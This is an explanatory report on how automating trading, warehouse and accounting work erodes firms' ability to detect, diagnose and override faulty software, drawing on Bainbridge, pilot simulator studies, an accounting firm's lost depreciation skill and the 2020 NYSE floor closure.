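# Automation and the loss of in-house oversight skill in trading and logistics firms

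## What does a firm need in order to monitor and override an automated system?

Trading firms, warehouses, distributors and supermarkets depend on many small decisions, such as what price to quote, which shelf to send a worker to, and how many crates of milk to order. People used to make nearly all of these decisions, but over the past forty years or so, firms have passed more and more of them to software. Futures trading, for instance, moved from shouting on exchange floors to point-and-click screens in the 1990s and to automated systems in the 2000s, according to *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from FIA, the futures industry's trade association. Some people stayed on to watch the software and take over when it fails. A firm's *oversight capacity* is its ability to detect that an automated system is going wrong, find out why, intervene,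 and carry on without the system if it must.

Suppose that when the US stock market opens at 9:30 a.m., a firm's trading software starts buying shares that no customer ordered. The firm needs someone to notice the problem and someone, possibly a different person, to understand what the software is doing. It also needs someone with both the means and the permission to stop it. Staff then have to serve the waiting customers and deal with the unwanted shares by hand. A warehouse has similar needs when its screens show full shelves, workers find them empty, and forty lorries are due out by noon.

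The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation removes the ordinary work that keeps operators able to handle abnormal situations. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, build this argument into an economic model of how organisations keep up the skill of checking. But a firm can also fail to override a system for reasons other than lost skill. The stop button may not work, or the only person allowed to press it may be unavailable. Telling lost skill from bad luck and bad equipment requires some definitions and a little knowledge of what the software does.

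### The software in question

In algorithmic trading, software decides when, where and how to send orders. Some of the firms that use it are market makers. *Market Maker*, an investor note from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a market maker as a firm that continuously quotes prices at which it will buy or sell a given stock. The danger is a stale quote, one that hasn't been updated since the market moved, because other traders will trade against it until someone withdraws it. Brokers, who trade for customers, rely on an order router, which is software that splits a customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sends those to trading venues.

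A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market, for example because the order is far too large or its price is far from the current one. A kill switch cancels the orders a trading firm already has in the market and stops its system from sending more. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading to have pre-trade controls and the power to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

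FIA and ESMA differ somewhat on how much firms should rely on a kill switch. FIA treats it as a last resort, and suggests that adequate pre-trade controls at the trader, the broker and the exchange might make it redundant. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, considers it essential, particularly when an algorithm is not behaving as expected. The difference affects the skill a firm needs, because people can set pre-trade limits in advance and without time pressure, while a kill switch depends on the judgement of whoever is at the desk when something goes wrong.

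Logistics software makes decisions more slowly than trading software, but it affects more of the working day. A warehouse management system tracks stock and directs staff or machines to move, pick and ship it. It may also assign a shelf to each incoming pallet, group customer orders into batches and plan each picker's route. Such systems assign tasks and measure workers' productivity in real time, often through handheld devices, according to *Digitalisation, Automation + Algorithmic Management*, a page from the ITF, the international federation of transport workers' unions.

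An *override* is a human decision to reject, change or stop what an automated system recommends or does. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examines a supermarket chain whose replenishment software recommended how much of each product a store should order. Store managers could override the software by changing its recommendations, and they consistently did so in data covering 19,417 combinations of item and store.

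Scheduling by software is now fairly common. In *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 10% of the German workers and 20% of the Spanish workers sampled had their work or shifts allocated automatically. *A Mixed-Integer Linear Program to create the shifts in a supermarket* (2024) describes a program that was given one hour to plan a week's work at a medium-to-large store, a job that took the store managers around six hours. The program also met every scheduling constraint, which the managers quite often failed to do.

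### The four parts of oversight capacity

Two invented faults show what each part involves. At a market maker, the data feed for one stock freezes and the software keeps quoting the old price. At a warehouse, a supplier switches from cases of 24 jars to cases of 12 and nobody updates the record, so the system counts twice as many jars as each new delivery contains.

To *detect* the frozen feed, someone at the market maker has to see that the firm's position in one stock keeps growing in the same direction. Under the European Commission's regulation, both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function independent of that trader must monitor in real time, and their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. In the warehouse, a picker finds an empty slot where the handheld shows stock. One empty slot means little, so somebody has to notice that the same jars are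 missing every time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, point out that monitoring can fail because the information is unavailable, because the person doesn't notice it, or because the person notices it but misreads it.

To *diagnose* a problem is to find its cause, which takes a good deal of the expertise. A growing position could come from a frozen feed, a software bug or a real rush of buyers, and in the last case the firm should move its price and keep trading. Empty slots could mean theft, a misplaced pallet or a wrong case size. At the broker Knight Capital in August 2012, staff saw unwanted positions piling up at the market's opening but could not quickly work out their source, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

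To *intervene* is to change what the system does. The market maker can pull its quotes in the one stock, or use the kill switch to pull them all. The kill switch requires much less diagnosis than pulling one stock's quotes, but it also shuts down whatever was working. A firm that is poor at diagnosis will therefore either hesitate or shut down much more than it needed to. The warehouse supervisor can correct the case size, or block the jars so that the system stops promising them to stores.

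Finally, the firm may have to *carry on* without the system. For this it needs a fallback, meaning the manual or simpler process it uses when the main system is unavailable. It also needs a skill reserve, meaning the unaided ability it still has when its automation fails. A market maker's staff can't quote hundreds of stocks by hand at machine speed, so carrying on mostly means getting rid of the unwanted shares sensibly. The European Commission's regulation sets a similar standard, requiring alternative arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions, staff trained in the continuity plan, and a yearly test of the plan. Carrying on is harder for the warehouse, where staff must pick from paper lists if the whole system goes down. If the software had been putting pallets wherever there was room, even staff who have worked there for years won't know where the jars are.

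A trading firm can usually stop, though at a cost, while a food distributor cannot stop for long. Gan and Gan argue that an organisation may need little or no reserve of human skill where it can safely delay the decision or suspend the service. So a decline in the skill needed to keep operating manually should hurt a food warehouse more than a trading desk. The reverse may well be true of the skill needed to detect and diagnose faults, because a trading fault can do its damage in minutes.

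Researchers who study AI oversight divide the subject a little differently. Gaube and colleagues describe a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective only with the power to make a difference ("causal power"), enough knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), self-control, and fitting intentions. As an example of how self-control can fail, they describe a monitoring job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Neither scheme has a separate step for running the business after an intervention, though Gaube and colleagues do count a human taking over from a failed system as one way for oversight to work. It deserves a separate step because a warehouse may still have forty lorries waiting after staff override the system.

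### Failures that look like lost skill

Skill erosion is the gradual loss of the ability to do or judge a task because a machine now does it. A firm can lose this ability even if no individual forgets anything, because the people who knew the work may retire and newcomers may never learn it. Skill erosion is hard to identify from outside because several other failures look much the same.

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of taking over from a machine when one has not been following what it was doing. A trader with twenty years' experience who comes back from lunch in the middle of an incident still has the skill but does not know what happened in the last half hour. Automation bias is a separate problem, the tendency to accept a machine's output or to miss what it fails to flag. For example, a store manager who could easily have spotted an absurd order might approve it because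 the software is normally right. Experts are prone to this bias too, and training or instructions have not prevented it, according to the 2010 work by Parasuraman and Manzey that Gan and Gan cite.

Gan and Gan offer a way to measure the difference. Give people new cases with known answers, some of which contain errors, and test them both with the automated checker and without it. Their sensitivity is

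d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of real errors they catch, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they wrongly flag, and z turns a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. In Gan and Gan's worked example, staff catch 50% of errors unaided, with 5% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.645. With the checker they catch 91.1%, and d′ rises to 2.993. Independent sources of evidence add up when one squares these scores, so the people account for 2.71 and the checker for the other 6.25.

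The firm can also score the checker alone on the same cases. If the checker is worth more alone than it adds to people's performance, then either both were picking up the same evidence or people were not making full use of the checker's evidence, perhaps because they deferred to it. Skill erosion would appear as a fall in people's unaided score from one test to the next. With 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones, the standard error on d′ is about 0.25, so the test could not reliably detect a small decline over a short interval.

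Enforcement orders and outage reports don't include scores like these, so real incidents have to be sorted more roughly. Some failures happen too fast for a person to stop them. Even if an alert arrives within the EU's five seconds, someone still has to read it, and a fast algorithm can send a great many orders in the meantime. Only an automatic control acts early enough to stop those orders. But a lack of time can be hard to distinguish from a lack of skill. An experienced person may need two minutes for a diagnosis that takes a novice an hour, so a failure blamed on lack of time sometimes happened because the experienced person had left.

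Even a skilled person may be unable to override an automated system without working tools and enough authority. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases where a human only seems to have influence, such as when a stop button malfunctions or a workplace ignores the human's actions by default. In trading, FIA warns that a major network failure at a firm can also affect the separate channels it would use to cancel orders, which leaves only the exchange's own automatic cancellation when a connection drops. The European Commission's regulation requires that risk and compliance staff have enough authority to challenge the traders, but Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a system's output quickly, whatever their formal powers.

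A firm may also have too few people to take over from the system. A warehouse might need sixty staff who can run a shift on paper and have only ten. Staff cuts are harder to classify because they can reduce both headcount and knowledge. A cut counts as skill erosion if the firm let its experienced planners go because the software now did the planning, and trained nobody to replace them, but not if it cut every department by a fifth in a bad year.

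Asking what would have prevented any of these failures helps show whether the firm lacked skill. If a working override button or fifty more people would have been enough, the firm probably had the skill it needed. The skill had eroded if only months of practice, or a hire from another firm, would have helped.

### A test for skill lost to competition

The suspicion about trading and logistics goes further than a decline in skill. It is that firms gave the skill up because their rivals were automating and they could not afford to stay behind. A case supports that only if four things are true of it:

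1. The firm once had the skill.
2. Automation removed the practice that kept the skill alive.
3. Competition drove the automation.
4. The loss changed an outcome.

A firm can lose a skill only if it once had it, which excludes more cases than one might expect. No trader ever revised a thousand quotes a second by hand, so nobody can have lost that ability. A trading firm that was founded by programmers and never employed floor traders had no floor-trading skill to lose. Its oversight may still be poor, but not because its skills eroded.

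The arrival of software is not enough to show that staff have lost practice, because they may go on doing part of the work. The supermarket managers who kept changing the software's orders were still using some judgement about what their stores needed, whether or not they judged well. A record of how often people did the task unaided before and after the software arrived would be better evidence.

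Competition is the hardest of the four to establish, because firms automate for several reasons at once. *The Future of Warehousing* (2025), a survey of 322 people who make decisions about warehouse technology, lists growing complexity in e-commerce, labour shortages and pressure for faster deliveries as the background to the spread of automation. Pressure for faster deliveries suggests competition, but a labour shortage would push a firm towards robots even if it had no rivals in its own market. Similarly, a monopolist would have reason to use the shift-planning program to save a manager five hours. Establishing competition as a cause would require evidence that firms automated in response to particular rivals, or that they knew they were giving up a useful skill and felt they had no choice.

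A fair test of whether lost skill affected the outcome is what a person who still had that skill would have achieved with the time and tools available that day. If a missing pre-trade control let the orders through and the damage was complete within seconds, that person would have changed nothing, and the case is about a missing control. A case can also meet every condition except competition. A firm that lost skill through ordinary cost-cutting is just as exposed, so its case is still evidence of erosion, but not of erosion caused by competition.

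The outcome condition is also biased toward failures. A trader who spots a frozen feed in ten seconds and pulls the quotes leaves no enforcement order. Published incidents can show that oversight failed, and sometimes why, but they are a poor guide to how often it worked.

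## How does automation weaken the skill needed to check it?

The best-known answer comes from research on process control, such as in chemical plants and power stations. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make an operator's job harder because it takes away the easy parts and leaves the difficult ones.

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who think operators are unreliable tend to automate everything they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers did not know how to automate: watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

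Taking over by hand requires a feel for the process. When an experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting, he makes few adjustments and the output settles quickly, whereas a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching screens may handle the plant like a beginner. He will also struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. He usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs more skill than normal.

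Working out what has gone wrong requires knowing how the process behaves. People build this knowledge by acting on the process and seeing the result, and they readily recall only what they use often, so classroom teaching without practice mostly doesn't stick. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that nobody could expect later generations to have those skills. If that is right, a firm's oversight could look sound for a decade or two after automation and then weaken as the people with those skills retire, even if the software hasn't changed.

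An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, which is another example of the out-of-the-loop problem.

Monitoring an automated system is harder than it sounds. People cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so an automatic alarm has to spot rare faults, and someone then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The firm installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so no person can check its decisions one by one as it makes them. An operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and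 that takes a good idea of what acceptable results look like.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she thought training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Frequent alarms keep operators in practice at no extra cost, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. That spending is probably hard to justify to a finance director.

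Much of this argument rests on reasoning. Bainbridge cited experiments for individual steps, such as the limits of attention, but she had no measurements of operators getting worse over the years. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual, so some people will evidently keep up a skill if they can still run the process by hand.

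### How fast unused skills fade

Psychologists usually study skill decay by teaching people a task and testing them again after a break. In 1998 Arthur and colleagues pooled such studies in a meta-analysis. According to Gan and Gan's summary, it found that unused skills decay, and that they decay faster for mental tasks and tasks scored on accuracy than for physical ones. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, criticises the older reviews for relying mainly on gaps of days or weeks, when people at work may go months or years without using a skill. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after first qualifying in it.

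A newer meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers longer gaps and draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports. Performance fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about thirteen months. People who are out of practice therefore tend to become inaccurate sooner than they become slow, which is a problem if their job is to catch errors.

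These rates don't apply directly to office work, because the meta-analysis covers only skills with a physical component. That leaves out most of what it takes to spot a frozen price or a wrong case size. A separate meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, pooled 111 results and found a moderate average decline of 0.38. The decline was close to nothing within a day and ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 over longer periods, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. It seems well established that skills fade without use, but these findings don't provide a reliable way to calculate when a particular planner will lose hers.

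These findings are also hard to apply to automation, because most of the studies are about people who stopped doing a task, whereas people who oversee software still watch it being done. Watching may be enough to maintain the skill.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

The best evidence on how automation weakens this skill comes from pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. They flew with the autopilot, by hand with steering guidance from a computer, and by hand using only the basic instruments.

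The pilots' hand flying held up rather well. During the arrival, pilots using only the basic instruments went off course in 1 of 48 checks and strayed from the assigned speed in 7 of 48. With the autopilot on, they strayed from the assigned speed in 4 of 48, but the difference is not statistically significant. Their hand flying was worse in the hectic minutes after an aborted landing, when they missed the assigned speed 12 times out of 32 in one of the hand-flown conditions. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the aids switched off.

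The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft along its route and turns it at each waypoint, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacon. All but one tuned the beacon correctly and all but one reached it, so they still knew how to use the equipment. But they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots never set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after the aborted landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

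Finally, the researchers disabled the automatic warnings and introduced three instrument faults without telling the pilots. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
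| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they were less reliable at diagnosing the problem, and a correct diagnosis often came too late or did not lead to the right action. Half of the pilots set off the stall warning between four and thirteen times before they resolved the airspeed fault. Pilots who said their airline's training sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

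The thinking skills faded more than the hand skills partly because people can drill a hand skill until it runs without conscious thought, and a skill learned that well survives long breaks. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots' hand skills were surprisingly well preserved, but their ability to recall procedures, do mental calculations and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. Navigating without a computer takes continuous thought, however well the pilot once learned it. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science.

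Another reason is inattention. Airlines expect pilots to follow what the computer is doing and check it against their charts, which should keep their navigation skills in practice. The researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the flight management computer on, 20% of the answers were about something other than the flight, compared with 5% when it was off. The pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). So monitoring may well preserve a thinking skill if people actually follow what the system is doing, but a system that rarely fails gives them little reason to pay attention.

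That explanation is only suggestive, because the study had 16 volunteers and no earlier scores to compare. Pilots who were already weaker may daydream more. The pilots had also practised their manual and mental skills unequally, since 11 of them sometimes flew with the autopilot off, while none ever navigated by beacon for practice. That could explain some of the difference between the two kinds of skill. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the pilots' ability to read the basic instruments also held up, and hardly any of them practised that.

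Hand-flying skills do suffer somewhat. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand from the basic instruments. They divided the pilots into four groups by rank and by short-haul or long-haul flying, and scored how far each pilot strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who fly only a few times a month and use automation heavily, did worse. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. This need not contradict Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors big enough to matter in operation, because a pilot's flying can get rougher for quite a while before it becomes dangerous.

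Long-haul pilots fly less often and use more automation, so Haslbeck and Hoermann's comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Either way, seniority gave little protection. A head of operations who planned warehouse shifts by hand for twenty years, but last did so ten years ago, may be less able to take over than a junior colleague who did it last month. Some pilots also avoid the manual flying they need for practice because they don't want to trigger their airline's data-monitoring alerts, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025).

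The pilot studies are more worrying than reassuring for trading and logistics firms. Pilots found it hardest to keep track, notice what didn't fit and work out why. Checking an order router or a replenishment system consists of these same tasks and takes almost no manual skill.

### An accounting firm that forgot how to do a task

The closest documented case of a whole firm losing such a skill comes from accounting. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a Northern European firm of nearly 1,000 employees they call AccComp. One of its units kept the books for other companies, including energy companies with large, complicated holdings of equipment.

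The skill was fixed-asset accounting. A company that buys a machine spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. In AccComp's country, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation it reports for tax, and an accountant has to track the difference. Otherwise it grows from year to year and becomes hard to trace. The law changes often and offers little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mostly by doing it.

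Until 2008 AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then bought specialised software, which the researchers call FAMSyst. Staff entered the price of each asset and a depreciation method, and FAMSyst calculated the rest and produced a finished tax report. As a precaution, AccComp appointed one accountant as "key user" to attend outside training and teach the others. FAMSyst could also display the reasoning behind its calculations.

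Seven years later, in 2015, senior managers scrapped FAMSyst because they wanted all of the firm's accounting on one platform. The new platform had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user disliked the decision and soon left. Some months after the change, the tax agency and AccComp's clients began to ask about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, a task FAMSyst had always done automatically. Amy, one of the accountants (all names are pseudonyms), said they hadn't really known they had to do this. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. AccComp called in consultants from FAMSyst's vendor, who traced the differences with a spreadsheet model and produced correct reports. Another accountant said the firm would have faced sanctions without these corrections.

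The researchers came across this by accident. In November 2016, they were interviewing AccComp's staff about automation in general when three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling with fixed assets. The study eventually included 25 interviews with 16 people, of whom 13 worked at AccComp, two at the vendor and one at the national accounting association.

The case meets three of the four conditions for skill lost to competition fairly well. AccComp had the skill, the software removed the practice, and clients got wrong accounts as a result. The fourth condition, competition, is harder to establish. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, quotes a manager who said that margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was "the way to go". But the accountants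 also disliked the work and were delighted to be rid of it, and they might have felt the same at a firm with no rivals.

### How reliance fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill through feedback loops. A firm can lighten a burdensome task in two ways. Its staff can attend closely to the work and get better at it, which takes time, or they can hand it to software, which brings relief at once. Both responses form *balancing* loops, in which a heavier burden prompts a response that reduces it.

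Handing work over to software that is always right makes people complacent. They pay less attention, and their skill declines. If they ever have to do the task themselves, they find it harder than before, which makes the software look even more indispensable. This is a *reinforcing* loop, because each turn makes the firm more dependent on the software.

At AccComp attention slipped in three respects:

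- **Awareness of the activity.** The accountants stopped following the steps between the figures they typed in and the report that came out. They rarely opened the function that would have explained them.
- **Upkeep of competence.** Amy often tuned out during internal training on changes in the rules, since the vendor would build the changes into the software anyway.
- **Checking of output.** Staff sent reports to the tax agency without examining them, though they were legally responsible for them. When the agency sent questions, Mary copied and pasted the answers that FAMSyst suggested.

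A second reinforcing loop involved management. The software freed the accountants for other work, so the unit got more done with the same people, and managers saw no reason to insist on training that nobody seemed to need. Only the key user had to attend the outside courses. The firm encouraged the others to attend but never tested their knowledge.

The interviews support most of these links, especially the growing trust and the unread explanations. They can't show how much of the decline came from complacency and how much from seven years of not doing the work, which might have weakened even an attentive accountant's skill. The researchers also showed the model to four practitioners at two other accounting firms, who found it convincing. Their response shows that the model is plausible but doesn't test the causes it proposes.

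A firm could also let the skill decline knowingly. In Gan and Gan's model, managers foresee the loss of skill and weigh it against the cost of practice. The better the automatic checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working, so managers pay for less of it. In their numerical example, an organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors in normal running, against 86.8% with the weakest. When the checker first fails, the organisation that had the best one catches only 21.5% of errors, while one that had a less informative checker catches 75%. These figures come from a model, but they suggest that warning managers about complacency won't always be enough, because some will have calculated that keeping the skill in reserve isn't worth the cost.

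### Why neither staff nor managers noticed

Nothing prompted AccComp's accountants to find out what they had forgotten, because FAMSyst worked and neither the tax office nor the auditors complained about its reports. Sue, who had been with the firm for 15 years, said when asked about the risk that there had been no danger because the software worked. John, the team leader, recalled that nobody had realised at the time that their skills could erode.

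People are also poor judges of skills they no longer use. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their results on all five manoeuvres fell below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate. A manager who relied on staff's own assessments would presumably overestimate their skill.

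The precautions at AccComp may even have made things worse. The accountants could call up explanations by pressing a key, so they felt that they could always look things up. The key user knew the rules, so the firm seemed to have that knowledge until that person resigned. Managers did not realise how much of the work FAMSyst was doing. Carol, who ran the unit and was highly proficient in fixed assets, was surprised when an accountant told her that certain numbers in the tax report came "from the FAMSyst report".

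The accountants couldn't say what they needed from the replacement. According to the 2018 paper, somebody had decided to leave out what they took to be a "luxury feature", which was actually the function that allocated the depreciation differences. The accountants had lost the skill to do this task and no longer knew that it existed, so they couldn't warn anyone about the omission.

### How far one firm's memories can be trusted

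AccComp is a single firm, and the researchers reconstructed most of its story from what people remembered. Only four interviewees had experienced the erosion first-hand. Nobody had measured the accountants' ability before 2008, so the size of the loss is unknown. The two papers also differ on details. In the 2018 paper, the firm used the software for over a decade instead of seven years, and the depreciation differences went unallocated for two years.

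Some of the "erosion" was skill that newer staff had never fully acquired. Amy and Mary joined the department at about the time FAMSyst arrived, and according to the 2018 paper, one accountant, evidently Amy, had never done the work by hand and so had no manual skill to lose. Sue had long experience from before the system arrived. The team therefore included both of Bainbridge's generations, an older member whose knowledge had gone rusty and younger ones who had never fully learned the work. Testing individuals before and after automation would have detected only Sue's loss, although the firm suffered from both problems.

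### How AccComp got the skill back

The accountants started with an offline version of FAMSyst, the old software, in which they could still open past client records. They used its spreadsheets to work out how it had calculated its figures, which was enough for the simpler cases. For the rest, they studied the tax rules and the FAMSyst manual, asked colleagues in other departments, and paid the vendor's consultants for help with the hardest problems. AccComp ran workshops on example cases and sent staff on Chamber of Commerce courses, with attendance now compulsory. It also had the accountants write manuals so that the firm would keep their knowledge if they resigned.

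Skills were clearly improving by the middle of 2017, about two years after the switch. The researchers give no figure for the cost, but the firm paid for consultants and courses, lost some of its clients' trust and used a great deal of staff time. One accountant who used to do fixed assets on the side now spent most of her time on them, and John called the period "really excruciating".

AccComp's circumstances were also fairly favorable. The old records survived, the vendor was willing to help, and the firm could correct a wrong tax report months later, whereas a wrong trade or a missed delivery can't be corrected that late. The firm still tried to build support for the more repetitive fixed-asset work into the new platform, but it now expected the whole team, rather than one key user, to know how the work was done.

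## Where did traders' skill go when trading was automated?

AccComp kept its accountants after automating their work, but most of the people who traded shares by hand have left. Whatever skill survived now belongs mainly to the programmers and risk staff who came after them, or is built into the software.

### What people on the trading floor knew

Every trade on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) once took place on its trading floor. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020) describes the two main jobs there. Floor brokers act as agents for investment funds, financial firms and wealthy individuals, and look for the best price by bidding against each other or dealing with a specialist. A specialist is the market maker for certain stocks and must keep trading in them orderly. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management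 in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) explains that specialists had to buy in a falling market and sell in a rising one, even when this badly hurt their earnings.

Large orders made a broker's job hard. If other traders learn that a fund wants to sell half a million shares, the price may drop before the fund finishes selling. A good broker therefore needed to know who might want the shares and who would only take advantage of the information. Janzen, Smith and Carter (2013) point out that traders who called out their bids in person knew about the flow of orders and who might buy or sell, which electronic systems don't show. The Congressional Research Service quotes an observer who attributed the brokers' advantage partly to "hanging out with the other traders".

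This kind of knowledge could also help a firm oversee its software. If a market maker's algorithm keeps selling the same stock, someone who knows that a big pension fund has been buying all morning can judge more quickly whether the software is faulty.

The NYSE had about 2,000 floor brokers a few decades ago but only a few hundred just before the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service. By then about 80% of its trading volume was electronic. Specialists are now called "designated market makers" and trade partly by hand and partly by algorithm.

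Banks made similar changes. Goldman Sachs's New York desk for US shares employed 600 traders at its height in 2000 and two by 2017, according to MIT Technology Review (2017). Automated programs, supported by 200 computer engineers, did the rest of the work. The bank also found that one engineer could replace four currency traders. The co-head of Goldman's electronic trading told Fortune (2020) that the bank's electronic share-trading business had five engineers for every salesperson.

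The drop from 600 to two covers one desk at one bank, so it probably overstates how far people had left the business as a whole. Across the industry that year, electronic trades brought in only about 45% of revenue from ordinary share trading, so people presumably still had a large part in the rest, whatever their job titles. Headcounts also measure jobs rather than skill. A bank that loses hundreds of traders certainly loses some of what they knew, but it may not have needed all of it.

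### What happened when the NYSE closed its floor

The pandemic provided an unusual chance to find out what the remaining floor traders contributed. On 23 March 2020, the NYSE closed its floor after two people there tested positive for COVID-19. Electronic trading continued and the designated market makers kept working remotely, but floor brokers could no longer execute trades.

Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared NYSE stocks before and after the NYSE closed its trading floor with similar stocks on Nasdaq, a rival exchange that was already fully electronic. If, for example, trading costs rose by 10% for the NYSE stocks and 7% for the Nasdaq stocks, the researchers would attribute the extra three percentage points to the loss of the floor, assuming that costs would otherwise have risen by the same percentage in both groups.

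They found that the closure made the market worse. The spread between buying and selling prices widened. Pricing errors, the temporary departures of a stock's price from its underlying value, rose by 2–6%, according to *Not so fast, robots* (2023), a summary from Roesch's university, the University at Buffalo. In the 2020 working paper, which Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* quotes at length, the effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions, when the exchange gathers many orders and executes them at a single price. The researchers thought that floor traders helped most there because the work was least routine.

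The NYSE reopened the floor in stages, which let the researchers examine why people mattered. About 80 floor brokers, a quarter of the total, came back on 26 May, but no designated market makers did, according to *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*, an analysis by SIFMA, a securities industry association. Some market makers returned on 17 June and could run auctions by hand, but they could not accept spoken bids and offers, according to Mondo Visione's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens To Designated Market Makers* (2020). Brogaard and colleagues concluded from the two reopenings that people who meet in person share valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch said people also mattered because clients can let a broker use some discretion on their behalf.

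Cboe, an options exchange in Chicago, acknowledged that some customers could not get their riskiest and most complex orders done while its trading floor was shut, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*. None of the exchange operators had a major technical glitch, despite record volumes. The electronic systems handled routine business well, and people were missed mainly on the difficult orders.

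Other researchers looked at the same closure and found little harm, or even an improvement. Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, studied the closing auction, which sets each stock's final price of the day. Ordinary traders had to submit their orders by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers could add or cancel orders for their clients until ten seconds before 4 p.m. The exchange's running preview of the closing price left out the brokers' orders until 3:55 p.m. While the floor was shut, the volume matched by 3:55 p.m. rose from 56% to 84% of the final total, and the gap between the previewed price and the final one shrank by about a third. Both changes reversed when the brokers came back.

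We can't infer much about the brokers' skill from that improvement. If some traders can place late orders that the public can't see, banning those orders will make the preview more accurate, however skilled the traders are. Hu and Murphy's evidence on closing prices is weaker. Relative to Nasdaq, prices moved about four basis points (hundredths of a percent) further in the final auction than before, and only about half of that change reversed after the reopening. When a movement disappears by the next morning, it suggests that the closing price was wrong, but Hu and Murphy found no significant change in how much of each movement disappeared. The published version of *Vestigial Tails?* concludes that late orders give traders flexibility but make prices less accurate.

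The exchanges' own studies disagree, and each favors the exchange that produced it. NYSE researchers found wider spreads after the NYSE floor closed. Economists at Nasdaq, whose analysis appeared in Markets Media, found that opening prices on the NYSE were less accurate than Nasdaq's, and that the gap narrowed slightly after the closure. NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) reported that auctions after trading halts produced better prices when market makers returned from a second, shorter absence in January 2021. However, it only compared results before and after their return, and trading volume and volatility were also rising at the time.

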